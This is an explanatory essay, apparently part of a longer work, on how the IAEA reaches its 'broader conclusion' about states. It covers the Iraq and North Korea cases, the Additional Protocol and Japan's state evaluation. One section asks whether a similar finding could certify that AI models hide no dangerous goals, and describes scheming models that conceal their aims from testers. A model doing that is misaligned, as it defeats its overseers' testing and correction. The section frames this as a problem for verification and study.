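# The IAEA's "broader conclusion" and whether a similar finding could certify that AI systems hide no dangerous goals

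## What the broader conclusion says

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Once a year, it can draw the broader conclusion about a state, which is a finding that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". This finding is difficult to make mostly because "all" covers any uranium and plutonium the state might have kept back, as well as what it has reported to the IAEA. The IAEA can therefore make the finding only after it has looked for hidden nuclear work in that state and found no sign of any.

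The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency's public account of the procedure, sets out what must come first. ("Safeguards" is the IAEA's name for its measures to verify that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons.) Before it concludes anything about a state, the agency must have carried out a sufficient level of safeguards activities and evaluated all the safeguards-relevant information it has on that state. It must also have addressed the anomalies, questions and inconsistencies that turned up along the way, and decided whether any indication amounts, in its judgement, to a safeguards concern. For the broader conclusion it must have finished every evaluation and found no indication of any of the following:

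- diversion of declared nuclear material from peaceful activities, as when an operator removes spent fuel from a storage pond and leaves dummies in its place;
- undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared sites, as when a reactor that inspectors visit regularly also irradiates uranium that nobody has reported, and so makes plutonium off the books;
- undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere else in the state, such as an enrichment plant in a building that no inspector has heard of.

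Diversion is the easiest of these to detect, because inspectors have an inventory and can count, weigh and sample the material to check it. Undeclared production is harder to catch, but it happens at a site the IAEA knows about. For a secret plant, inspectors have neither an inventory nor a location, so the search has no obvious stopping point and somebody has to decide when it has gone far enough.

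The Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, makes that decision, and the Director General reports the result to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The IAEA (2013) describes its conclusions as independent, objective and based on the Secretariat's own findings. A state cannot write its own conclusion, and the Board does not vote on which states receive one.

### The treaty and the agreements behind the finding

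Most states come under safeguards through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party commits not to produce or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons and to place all of its nuclear material and activities under IAEA safeguards (IAEA 2015). To meet the safeguards commitment, it concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) with the agency. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a CSA covers all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities within the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere.

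Under a CSA, the state normally begins by declaring all its nuclear material in an initial report and then keeps that declaration up to date. Material or activities that it should have reported but did not are called undeclared. The term covers both a clandestine weapons programme and a laboratory's unreported experiment, and the IAEA often cannot tell at first which it has found.

The agency has to check that a state's declarations are correct, meaning that the reported material is where and what the state says it is, and complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. The IAEA holds that a CSA by itself gives it the right and the obligation to verify both. Some states have occasionally challenged that reading, but the agency has acted on it since the early 1990s.

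The IAEA's objectives for every state with a CSA include detecting undeclared material "in the State as a whole". A state may also conclude an Additional Protocol (AP), and the IAEA says that this does not change the scope of the safeguards agreement. The AP gives the agency wider access to information and locations, so it can find out more. The IAEA therefore reserves the broader conclusion for states with both agreements in force. For a state with only a CSA, it concludes only that the declared material stayed in peaceful use.

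### The ladder of findings

The finding at the top is one of several the IAEA can make, and which of them a state can receive depends on the kind of agreement it has in force. The 2025 totals below come from the IAEA's annual safeguards report, as reported in Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report. The EU (2026) gave the same figures for the top two rows when the Board discussed the report in June. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of them with CSAs, and drew conclusions for 179. It carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities in the field, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations.

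| Agreements in force | No indication found of | What the IAEA concludes | States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA and AP, all evaluations complete | Diversion; undeclared production or processing at declared sites; undeclared material or activities anywhere | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) | 75 |
| CSA and AP, evaluation of undeclared material and activities still going on | Diversion; undeclared production or processing at declared sites | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
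| CSA without AP | Diversion; undeclared production or processing at declared sites | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 32 |
| Item-specific agreement | Diversion of the listed material; misuse of the listed facilities or other items | The material, facilities and items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Voluntary offer agreement | Undeclared withdrawal of material from safeguards | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 |
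| CSA with an outdated small quantities protocol | No basis for a finding | No conclusion | 11 |
| NPT party with no CSA in force | No basis for a finding | No conclusion | 3 (outside the 190) |

These rows account for 189 of the 190 states. The remaining state is evidently Iran, which has a CSA. The IAEA reported on Iran separately and was unable to draw a conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities. The headline total of 179 equals the 190 states minus the 11 in the sixth row, so it must count Iran among the states with a conclusion, if only a partial one.

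States in the second and third rows receive the same sentence, with "declared" where the broader conclusion has "all", but for different reasons. The agency lacks the access for a full search in states without an AP, and has not finished the search in states with one. Neither case amounts to an accusation. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought its AP into force only in 2025, so its evaluation is unlikely to have got far. Ukraine lacks the finding because, as the EU told the Board, conditions outside its control keep the agency from verifying some declared material. A state's inclusion among the 63 is therefore very weak evidence of why it lacks the finding.

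The IAEA draws narrower conclusions for states with narrower agreements. Item-specific agreements cover only listed material, facilities and equipment in states outside the NPT. The IAEA named India, Israel and Pakistan in its account of 2024; Sada El-Balad mentions only India and Pakistan for 2025, but the totals leave room for a third state. Such a finding does not cover the rest of the country, and India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which the IAEA selects facilities from those the state has offered, and the state may withdraw material as the agreement provides. Under either kind of agreement, a state can receive a clean result while running an active weapons programme elsewhere in the country. The result's value depends on what the agreement allowed the agency to examine, and a reader who saw only the words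 "peaceful activities" could easily overestimate what it covers.

Small quantities protocols (SQPs) show how the IAEA treats a gap in its own evidence. An SQP is an attachment to a CSA that simplifies safeguards for a state with little or no nuclear material. The agency standardised the text in 1974. The IAEA explained in 2025 that the original protocol suspends the state's duty to supply an initial report on all its nuclear material, along with some of the agency's rights to verify. In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for a state that keeps the original text. Fifteen states were in that position for 2024. Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia then amended their protocols, reducing the number to 11.

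These are, on the whole, among the places least likely to have a nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA could presumably report, truthfully, that it has found no indication of diversion in any of them. It declines to do so because it has not had the reports and access needed to make such a statement informative.

The number of states that receive the broader conclusion changes slowly. It was also 75 for 2024, the year Morocco first received it. Nearly three decades after states began to adopt the AP in 1997, the IAEA makes its strongest finding for somewhat over half of the states that have the protocol in force, and for about 40 per cent of all states where it applies safeguards.

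### Credible and absolute assurance

The IAEA says that it aims at "credible assurance" under every type of agreement, "as it is not possible to provide absolute assurance". Even its strongest finding therefore means that the agency has looked hard enough, and in enough of the right places, that its failure to find undeclared material is good evidence, but not proof, that the state has none.

How good depends on how likely the search was to succeed had there been something to find. A small calculation makes the dependence plain. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a state is hiding nuclear work, and let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the search finds such work if it is there. Assume too that an innocent state always comes out clean. After a clean result, the probability that the state is hiding something is

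*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose *p* starts at 10 per cent, a figure invented for illustration. If the search would catch hidden work nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the probability of such work to about 1 per cent. If it would catch hidden work only three times in ten, the probability falls to about 7 per cent. If the agency did not search, the probability stays at 10 per cent, as it does for the states with outdated SQPs. "No indication found" is true in all three cases, but it would establish that none exists only if *d* were exactly 1, which no inspectorate can claim for a whole country.

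The conditions about sufficient activity and complete evaluation therefore matter at least as much as the "no indication" tests that follow them, because they are the agency's grounds for thinking that *d* is reasonably high. Where they are not met, the absence of evidence does not help the state much. Fakti's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran* quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, as saying that there is no evidence that Iran is building a bomb, and also that the agency will be unable to confirm that Iran's programme is exclusively peaceful until Tehran cooperates on the outstanding issues. The two statements are consistent because inspectors can find no evidence of a bomb without having seen enough to confirm that the programme is peaceful.

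The broader conclusion is worded in the past tense ("remained") and covers one year, so the IAEA has to draw it again for the next. It also concerns only what a state did with its material. A government with a large civilian enrichment industry can have the broader conclusion and still keep the skill and equipment to make weapons-grade uranium later, and the finding does not predict whether it will want to.

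### The corresponding question about AI

An AI model gets its behaviour from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers. Its developers cannot read its aims from those numbers as they would read instructions in an ordinary program. A hidden goal is an aim that a model pursues while concealing it from its developers and testers, and acting on such a goal covertly is called scheming. Like undeclared nuclear work, a hidden goal is missing from the record the examiner receives. Testers can establish that a model behaved well in every test, which is roughly what inspectors establish about declared material, but still not know whether it has an aim the tests did not reveal.

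Suppose states had given one international body the exclusive right to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the time. While that arrangement lasted, there would be only one developer to examine, and the body could halt work on a model that gave cause for concern. Once it gave up its exclusive rights, many developers would have such models or know how to build them, and nobody could count on recalling every copy. If a model with a hidden goal had by then helped write the code or training data for its successors, they might have the same defect. Before giving up its rights, the body would therefore have good reason to want a statement, like the broader conclusion, that examiners with wide access had completed their evaluations, followed up the anomalies and found no indication of a hidden goal. It would then have to ask what the detection probability had been. Nuclear inspectors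 have some basis for an answer, because uranium and plutonium have mass, emit radiation and leave particles behind. It is much less clear what traces a hidden goal leaves and whether examiners would recognise them.

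## Iraq and North Korea: why checking declared material was not enough

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq looked for physical traces of nuclear work almost entirely at sites Iraq had declared, so the traces were of little use to them. In North Korea in 1992, about two months after inspections began, samples from a declared plant showed that something was wrong with the country's declaration. Largely because of these two cases, the agency now judges whole states and is reluctant to draw conclusions about all of a country's nuclear material when it has seen only part of the country.

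### Safeguards before 1991

Inspectors went to agreed points in the facilities that a state had declared under its CSA and checked the operator's records against the material there. They left seals and cameras to show whether anyone had moved material between visits. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Noah Mayhew, 2020) describes this as work at the "facility level". The agency concentrated on declared material, with few exceptions, such as checks for unreported irradiation at research reactors.

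The IAEA checked declared material carefully. In 1991 it issued about 17,000 metal seals and verified about 14,000, according to its annual report for that year, and it ran a blind test of its own staff using deliberately altered seals. This gave it some idea of how often it would miss tampering. It also had numerical goals for detecting the loss of a significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one nuclear explosive device. It had no comparable way to estimate its chance of noticing an undeclared building.

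The agency's annual statement covered the same ground as its inspections. In the first, for 1976, the agency reported no diversion of a significant quantity of safeguarded material in any of the 40 states it had inspected. Later statements differed little. Mayhew records that for 1990 the agency had detected no event that would indicate diversion of safeguarded material or misuse of safeguarded facilities. It thought it reasonable to conclude that the material under safeguards "remained in peaceful nuclear activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for".

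Some of the reports behind these statements included reservations. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards: Reaching Safeguards Conclusions*, list several: the level of assurance depended on the type of agreement, on how far the state and its operators cooperated, and on the agency's staff and equipment. These were fair, but a reader could accept them all and still not notice that the main sentence did not cover material a state had failed to declare.

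The agreements did not require the agency to work so narrowly. When states negotiated the standard text of the CSA after the NPT entered into force, they rejected a proposal to confine inspection to material that a state had reported. Hibbs and colleagues therefore attribute the narrow focus to practice rather than law. Valery Bytchkov, a safeguards specialist whom Mayhew interviewed, thinks the text encouraged it, because the first part of a CSA covers the whole state but the detailed procedures in the second part follow an older model built around single facilities. Both accounts can be right, since the agency had a duty to check that declarations were complete but few tools for doing so. The main tool was the special inspection, an additional visit that the agency can request when its information is inadequate. Before 1992 it had formally invoked that power only three times, always at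 declared locations.

### What lay next to the inspected sites in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT with a CSA in force. In April 1991 the UN Security Council made nuclear inspections a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War, and Iraq submitted a new declaration. It dealt mainly with the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, according to an IAEA inspection report to the Council. The agency already knew the site. Its list of safeguarded installations for 1991 includes a fuel fabrication laboratory and a separate store there. When the first team arrived in May, it found that bombs had hit every important building with great precision, according to a later account in the IAEA's *Bulletin*.

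By October the agency had sent seven teams, which had spent more than 2,000 person-days in the country. In the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the 33rd Meeting* (1991), Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, reported that they had found previously unknown enrichment programmes "in the billion-dollar range" and documents from an advanced effort to develop a weapon. Iraq replied that it had taken no political decision to build a bomb. Iraq had tried several ways of enriching uranium, including gas centrifuges, lasers, chemical separation and electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which sorts heavier from lighter uranium atoms by bending beams of them in a magnetic field. It had also separated plutonium on a laboratory scale. Mayhew cites one estimate that Iraq could have had a weapon by the autumn of 1993 if nobody had found the programme.

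Part of Iraq's covert programme was near the open research that was under safeguards, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. Iraq had EMIS equipment at Tuwaitha and at another site, Tarmiya, and removed and hid it after the war, according to an account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Inspectors who came to Tuwaitha to verify declared fuel had no routine right to enter the other buildings there. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), of the Congressional Research Service, describe the weapons programme as "virtually undetected" by the annual inspections of declared facilities.

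The agency's earlier finding about Iraq's declared material had nevertheless been accurate. Hibbs and colleagues point out that the questions raised after 1991 did not concern this material. Iraq's highly enriched reactor fuel was still under safeguards, and one of the agency's next tasks was to remove it. The agency had also said that it did not detect misuse of safeguarded facilities, but this may have been true only because inspectors missed it. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, says that Iraq pursued its programme at declared as well as undeclared facilities.

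Those inspections had almost no chance of detecting the separate enrichment programme, so a clean result should have barely changed a reader's estimate of the risk. The result was not grounds for reassurance about Iraq as a whole, because inspectors had not searched the whole country.

Even with powers far beyond those of an ordinary safeguards agreement, the IAEA took more than four years to establish where Iraq had run its centrifuge programme. The agency had long suspected that the work did not take place at Tuwaitha, as Iraq claimed, but only in 1995 could it confirm that the site was Rashdiya, in the northern suburbs of Baghdad.

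Blix told the General Assembly that no inspectorate could comb a country "in blind search" of undeclared installations. He said inspectors would need information from other governments, for example from satellites, an unequivocal right to go anywhere, and strong backing when a state refused. In Iraq, the Security Council had provided the access and backing, and a UN commission had used information from member states to choose suspect sites. Inspectors had much less of all three under an ordinary CSA.

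### North Korea's mismatched samples

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its CSA into force only in April 1992. In its initial report, submitted on 4 May, it listed a nearly completed plant at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. This was a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve spent reactor fuel and chemically separate the plutonium from the radioactive waste. North Korea said it had run the plant once, in 1990, on damaged fuel rods from its 5-megawatt reactor, and had obtained a small amount of plutonium.

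Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. Both carry an isotopic record of the fuel they came from, because the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more the proportions of its plutonium isotopes change. Plutonium and waste from one batch of fuel should therefore match each other and the fuel's declared history. Analysts can also estimate when someone last purified a plutonium sample, since one of its isotopes decays into americium at a known rate.

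The samples did not agree. Blix set out the discrepancies to the Security Council in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) has published:

- The waste had an isotopic composition which implied that North Korea had some plutonium it had not declared.
- The declared plutonium implied the existence of waste that inspectors had not seen.
- The analyses pointed to several reprocessing campaigns, where North Korea admitted only one.

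He compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves from different pairs; there ought to be two more somewhere.

These measurements were strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, but they gave very little indication of how much plutonium was missing from it. A sample gives only proportions, which are the same whether the tank holds a little waste or a great deal. Inspectors therefore could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium came to "grams or kilograms", as Blix put it, so it could have been the product of a laboratory experiment or a large part of what a bomb requires. They also could not determine which reactor had supplied the fuel. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency could not exclude undeclared reprocessing of fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor or from a smaller research reactor.

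To estimate the amount, inspectors needed to find the rest of the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but Blix said that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, a significant quantity would leave 1,600 cubic metres, about two-thirds of an Olympic swimming pool, which is hard to hide. Satellite images, supplied by the United States according to a history on a United Nations site, showed two likely waste stores at Nyongbyon that were missing from the initial report. Two IAEA officials had visited one of them, a building, in September 1992 and had seen a single storey with some military equipment in it. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower level, which landscaping now hid. At the other, somebody had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees.

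North Korea refused to allow sampling at either site, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency should not use information from a third party. Blix replied that military equipment could not make a site immune, though he offered arrangements to protect legitimate secrets. On the third-party information, the IAEA said that its doubts came from its own analysis of samples North Korea had provided, and that given those doubts it could not ignore the images. This answer is fairly strong, because the images showed inspectors where to look, but the mismatch would have existed without them.

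On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two sites, the first such request for undeclared locations. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, because it had refused access and cooperation, and referred the case to the Security Council. The Board found that the agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion, but it did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium to a weapon. Blix had reminded the Council that inconsistencies are common and that states usually clear them up when inspectors ask.

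The question of the missing plutonium remained unresolved. A decade later, the IAEA still said in its *Report by the Director General* that it could not verify that the 1992 declaration was complete and correct. In September 2022, the agency said it had not had access to any location in North Korea since April 2009, as quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project.

Inspectors caught the discrepancy in North Korea because the undeclared reprocessing had apparently taken place in a declared plant and left traces in material they were entitled to sample. Iraq's enrichment programme used separate equipment and undeclared uranium, and it left the safeguarded fuel untouched. Ordinary checks can expose hidden work that affects declared material, but finding a separate programme like Iraq's requires looking beyond what the state has declared.

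### From correct to complete

In its statement for 1991, published in June 1992, the agency kept a finding about material "placed under Agency safeguards". But after reporting Iraq's violation, it also conceded, as it had not in earlier statements, that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection by the Agency", particularly at undeclared facilities. It attributed this to limits in the information available and in existing safeguards practices. In effect, the agency was acknowledging that its clean findings had never shown whether a state had hidden plants.

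The Board had begun to act a few months earlier. Hibbs and colleagues say that in February 1992 it confirmed that the agency must provide assurance of both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations. The IAEA's record from the time, *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), is less explicit. It reports that the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful activities is under safeguards, and its right to carry out special inspections, which the Board expected to be rare. The later reading is still sound, because an inspectorate cannot ensure that all material is under safeguards without asking whether the state's list is complete. The IAEA's General Conference had already asked for a check of completeness in South Africa in 1991, and the safeguards statement for 1992 used both words about North Korea.

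At the same meeting the Board endorsed earlier reporting of new plants. States were to tell the agency about plans for a facility and submit a completed design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began. A state that built a plant in secret could then no longer claim that its declaration was not yet due. The change did not help inspectors find such a plant, and it applied to a state only after the detailed arrangements attached to its CSA had been amended.

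In December 1993 the Secretariat started a broader review, Programme 93+2. It divided its proposals into those the agency could carry out under existing CSAs and those that needed new legal authority. The Board approved the first group in June 1995. Under those proposals, analysts would fit all the information about a state's nuclear programme together and look for gaps and contradictions, rather than assess the results from each facility separately. The second group took until May 1997, when the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, the standard text for every AP with a state that has a CSA.

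### What the Additional Protocol allows

Article 2 of the protocol widens what a state must report. Besides its nuclear material, the state describes every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, and government-backed fuel-cycle research, even if it involves no nuclear material. The state also reports the manufacture of certain components, such as centrifuge rotors, and exports of specialised equipment. An IAEA brochure calls this an expanded declaration covering all aspects of the state's nuclear fuel cycle.

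The wider declaration makes it harder to conceal the preparations for a secret plant. A government that wants one needs workshops, imports and trained people, and it must now either report them or risk an omission that another state's export report or a scientific paper might contradict. But the state writes the declaration itself, and a state that hides an enrichment plant will presumably also hide the workshop that supplies it. The lists of reportable items also become outdated. Mayhew (2023) traces them to a Secretariat recommendation of January 1993, which borrowed an existing list of equipment for export reporting, and argues that it is appropriate to consider updating them for technological change. The research provisions cover the fuel cycle, not bomb design, so work like that at Al Atheer, Iraq's weapons development site, could largely fall outside them if it used no nuclear material.

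The protocol calls the visits it permits complementary access. How much access the agency has depends on the place.

| Place | Permitted purpose of the visit | What the state may offer if it cannot give access |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of a nuclear site; uranium mines; declared holdings of certain other material and waste | To assure the absence of undeclared material and activities | No substitute |
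| Declared places outside nuclear sites that hold no nuclear material, such as a component workshop | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Other means of answering the question |
| Any other place the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency, at first only by environmental sampling | Samples from an adjacent place, or other means |

Under Article 4, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or to check a facility's design, they can ask to see any other building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The shorter notice deals with the weakness that Iraq exploited at Tuwaitha, because an operator would struggle to strip a hall of heavy EMIS equipment in two hours. Elsewhere, a day is long enough to remove documents or a few small machines. The agency must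 also usually let the state explain a discrepancy before it asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The protocol therefore gives inspectors much less access than Blix had wanted and the Security Council had granted in Iraq, which was the right to go anywhere.

Environmental sampling can detect nuclear work even if a state cleans up before inspectors arrive. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium releases tiny particles that settle on walls and equipment or drift into soil and vegetation, and it is hard to remove them all. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect samples, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles, which can show enrichment to a level the state never declared. But a particle does not show how much material was handled, and it may have an innocent source, such as second-hand equipment that arrived contaminated. Sampling also cannot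 reveal work that used no nuclear material. The most important limit is that the agency needs to know roughly where to sample. The protocol allows sampling over wide areas, which might help find an unknown plant, but only after the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

Article 7 provides for managed access, which lets a state ask for arrangements that protect sensitive information during a visit, such as covering a control panel or keeping inspectors to an agreed route. The permitted grounds are commercial secrets, safety and physical security, and the risk of spreading knowledge useful for making weapons. The arrangements must still let the agency do what is necessary to provide credible assurance that the location has no undeclared material or activities. This weakens the excuse that North Korea used in 1993, since a state with real secrets can protect them and still let inspectors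 take a sample. However, managed access does not entitle inspectors to see everything in the room, and a state can spend time arguing over what to cover.

The protocol also limits how the agency may use its new information. Under Article 4, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the expanded declaration (quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* from PNNL, a US national laboratory). Inspectors may not check every declared workshop and laboratory in turn, as they would items in a fuel inventory. At nuclear sites they visit selected places, which makes it harder for a state to predict which buildings they will enter. Elsewhere they must have a question to resolve before they can visit. Much of the expanded declaration therefore goes unchecked on the ground, and its value depends on analysts noticing when something in it doesn't fit.

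The IAEA has these rights only where a state has consented to them, because states conclude an AP voluntarily. Without one, the agency must rely on the CSA and the special inspection, which a state can refuse, as North Korea did. A former head of the IAEA's safeguards department argued in a study for the Belfer Center and Carnegie Endowment that in certain cases the agency needs more authority than the two agreements together provide if it is to give adequate assurance in time. For other states, the IAEA expected that a CSA and an AP, once fully in use, would let it draw conclusions about both declared and undeclared material. In its report for 1999, it drew such conclusions for two states and first used the term "broader conclusion".

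## Japan: how a state earns the conclusion

The two states that received the new finding for 1999 were among eight with an AP in force at the end of that year: Australia, the Holy See, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, Monaco, New Zealand and Uzbekistan. The IAEA (2000) listed the eight but did not name the two, and it had not finished evaluating the other six. Seven states apparently received the finding for 2000, since a note that Australia's safeguards office attached to the IAEA's statement for that year names Australia, Ghana, the Holy See, Jordan, Monaco, New Zealand and Uzbekistan. None of the seven had a nuclear power station, and the IAEA had almost nothing to evaluate in Monaco or the Holy See.

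Japan was a much harder case. It operates power reactors and has built plants for both enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can yield material for a weapon. The *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), from the country's own Nuclear Regulation Authority, lists 116 nuclear facilities and 195 smaller locations under safeguards at the end of 2017, and describes Japan as the world's largest recipient of IAEA field verification. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tons of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tons of plutonium, or about 1,000 significant quantities.

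### Four years from protocol to finding

Japan began testing the AP's procedures before it had to comply with them. From March 1998 to December 1999, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities held trials of the new procedures, especially complementary access, and worked out which information managed access would need to protect. Japan signed the protocol on 4 December 1998, according to an IAEA profile of the country, and amended its nuclear law in 1999 to cover the new duties. The AP entered into force on 16 December 1999, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), which processes Japan's safeguards reports for the government.

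According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan submitted its first declaration under the Additional Protocol in June 2000, and inspectors made their first complementary access visit that November. The Secretariat drew the broader conclusion for 2003 and presented it to the Board in June 2004, four and a half years after the protocol took effect. Integrated safeguards, the adjusted and often lighter set of inspections that follows the conclusion, started on 15 September 2004. A few days later, Toshimitsu Motegi, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, told the IAEA's General Conference that no country with nuclear activities on such a scale had reached that stage before (*Statement by Mr. Toshimitsu Motegi*, 2004).

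The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Morocco took much longer. The UAE brought its AP into force in 2010. Gulf News' *The UAE pledges to uphold nuclear non-proliferation, promote peaceful nuclear technology* reports that 2025 was the fourth consecutive year for which the country received the conclusion, so the first must have been for 2022, about twelve years after the AP took effect. Morocco's AP dates from 2011, and its first conclusion was for 2024, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* records. Both countries have far smaller nuclear programmes than Japan, so the amount of material and the number of buildings cannot determine the pace.

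Cooperation probably explains more. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, say that some states with an AP lack the conclusion because the IAEA has found their cooperation deficient in important areas. Some of them are unwilling to help, but others have an authority that is short of staff, legal powers or technical knowledge. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2004) reports that about a fifth of the AP declarations in the preceding year arrived more than 30 days late, a few of them more than six months late. When the agency asked states for clarification, the answers were often incomplete, raised new questions, or had still not come.

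Japan was unusually well placed to avoid this. NMCC has existed since 1972 and employs about 160 people, who check operators' submissions before they go to the IAEA. The IAEA also had a practical reason to finish evaluating Japan, because it expected lighter inspection to save the most in countries with large fuel cycles. The UAE was building its first nuclear power station for much of the period, and evaluators may have found it hard to complete their assessment while the country's nuclear programme kept changing. However, the IAEA keeps its evaluations of individual states confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what delayed the UAE or Morocco.

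### How the IAEA evaluates a state

The Secretariat had to carry out a state evaluation before it could announce a conclusion about Japan. A state evaluation is a continuing comparison of all the safeguards-relevant information the Secretariat has about one country. Between 1997 and mid-2004, it produced 250 evaluation reports on 99 states. It made the procedure more systematic in the following decade, and the steps below follow that later version, which the agency adopted for Japan in a plan approved in September 2016.

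Evaluators work with three streams of information, which Stevens (2011), in *The Process of Drawing Safeguards Conclusions*, an IAEA lecture, sets out:

- **From the state:** accounts of its nuclear material, the designs of its facilities, its AP declarations and anything it reports voluntarily.
- **From the IAEA's own activities:** the results of inspections, design checks, complementary access, environmental samples, seals and cameras.
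- **From elsewhere:** scientific papers, news reports, trade publications, commercial satellite images and information from third parties, such as other governments.

Bytchkov and Cooley say in *IAEA Safeguards System* that the overwhelming majority of the agency's information comes from states and from its own work. Japan also contributes open-source material. Its safeguards office sends the IAEA translated abstracts of Japanese news articles every week and of academic papers every month, and supplies full translations on request. This helps an agency with few readers of Japanese, but the government under examination chooses the articles. The IAEA would need to search the Japanese press itself to notice an omission.

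The evaluators ask whether all this information is consistent, whether it gives a complete picture of the state's present and planned nuclear programme, and whether there is enough of it to draw a conclusion. Information can be consistent just because there is so little of it, and in that case they should collect more.

A state evaluation group does this work. It is a team of safeguards staff with different kinds of expertise, assigned to one country. The group records its analysis, including every anomaly, question and inconsistency, in a State Evaluation Report. It also carries out acquisition path analysis, in which it works out how the state could obtain material for a weapon if it tried. Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*, IAEA staff describing their own practice, list four steps:

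1. Bring together what the agency knows about the state's past, present and planned nuclear fuel cycle.
2. Identify the technically plausible paths and draw them as a diagram.
3. Assess the state's ability to carry out each step of each path, and what it might do to accomplish it.
4. Estimate how long each path would take.

A path counts as technically plausible if the state could use it to acquire at least one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. In *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, Renda, Kim and colleagues list the kinds of step that evaluators can combine into a path. A state could produce its own uranium or thorium concentrate, divert declared material, misuse a declared facility, process material in a secret facility, or import material without reporting it. The test concerns capability, so a government's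 good reputation does not rule out a path. Japan presumably has many plausible paths because of its technical skills and nuclear plants.

According to Renda and colleagues, the time estimate is the hardest part of the analysis because it depends on how difficult a task is and how good the state would be at it. Two groups could reach different estimates for the same country, which is one source of the argument over how much discretion the IAEA should have.

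The group derives technical objectives from the paths, setting out what inspectors and analysts need to be able to detect. It ranks them by the length of the path, the type and quantity of material, the state's capabilities, the agency's ability to detect the step, and the number of paths that share it. Cooley and Moran give the example of a state able to build a centrifuge plant, for which the agency might give high priority to detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. That objective would cover every path that runs through a hidden centrifuge plant, wherever it might be. The group then chooses measures that could meet each objective, more than one where possible, and schedules them in an annual plan.

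When something does not fit, the group asks the state for an explanation, looks for further information or sends inspectors. Inspectors carried out complementary access in Japan 455 times between November 2000 and the end of 2018. Nine in ten of these visits were to nuclear sites and similar declared places. Most of the others followed questions the IAEA had already put to Japan, and these visits were often to organisations that knew little about safeguards and needed briefing beforehand.

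The Secretariat then reviews the evaluation report internally, draws its conclusion for the year, and reports it to member states in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which goes to the Board. Nobody outside the Secretariat routinely checks the evaluation of a particular state. In 2004 a panel of outside evaluators reviewed the new system's methods, including those for state evaluations. The IAEA told its General Conference the next year that the panel had found the Secretariat had "generally done well". Bytchkov and Cooley report concerns about how thoroughly the groups review and document their work, and say that IAEA staff acknowledged such concerns in a 2019 paper.

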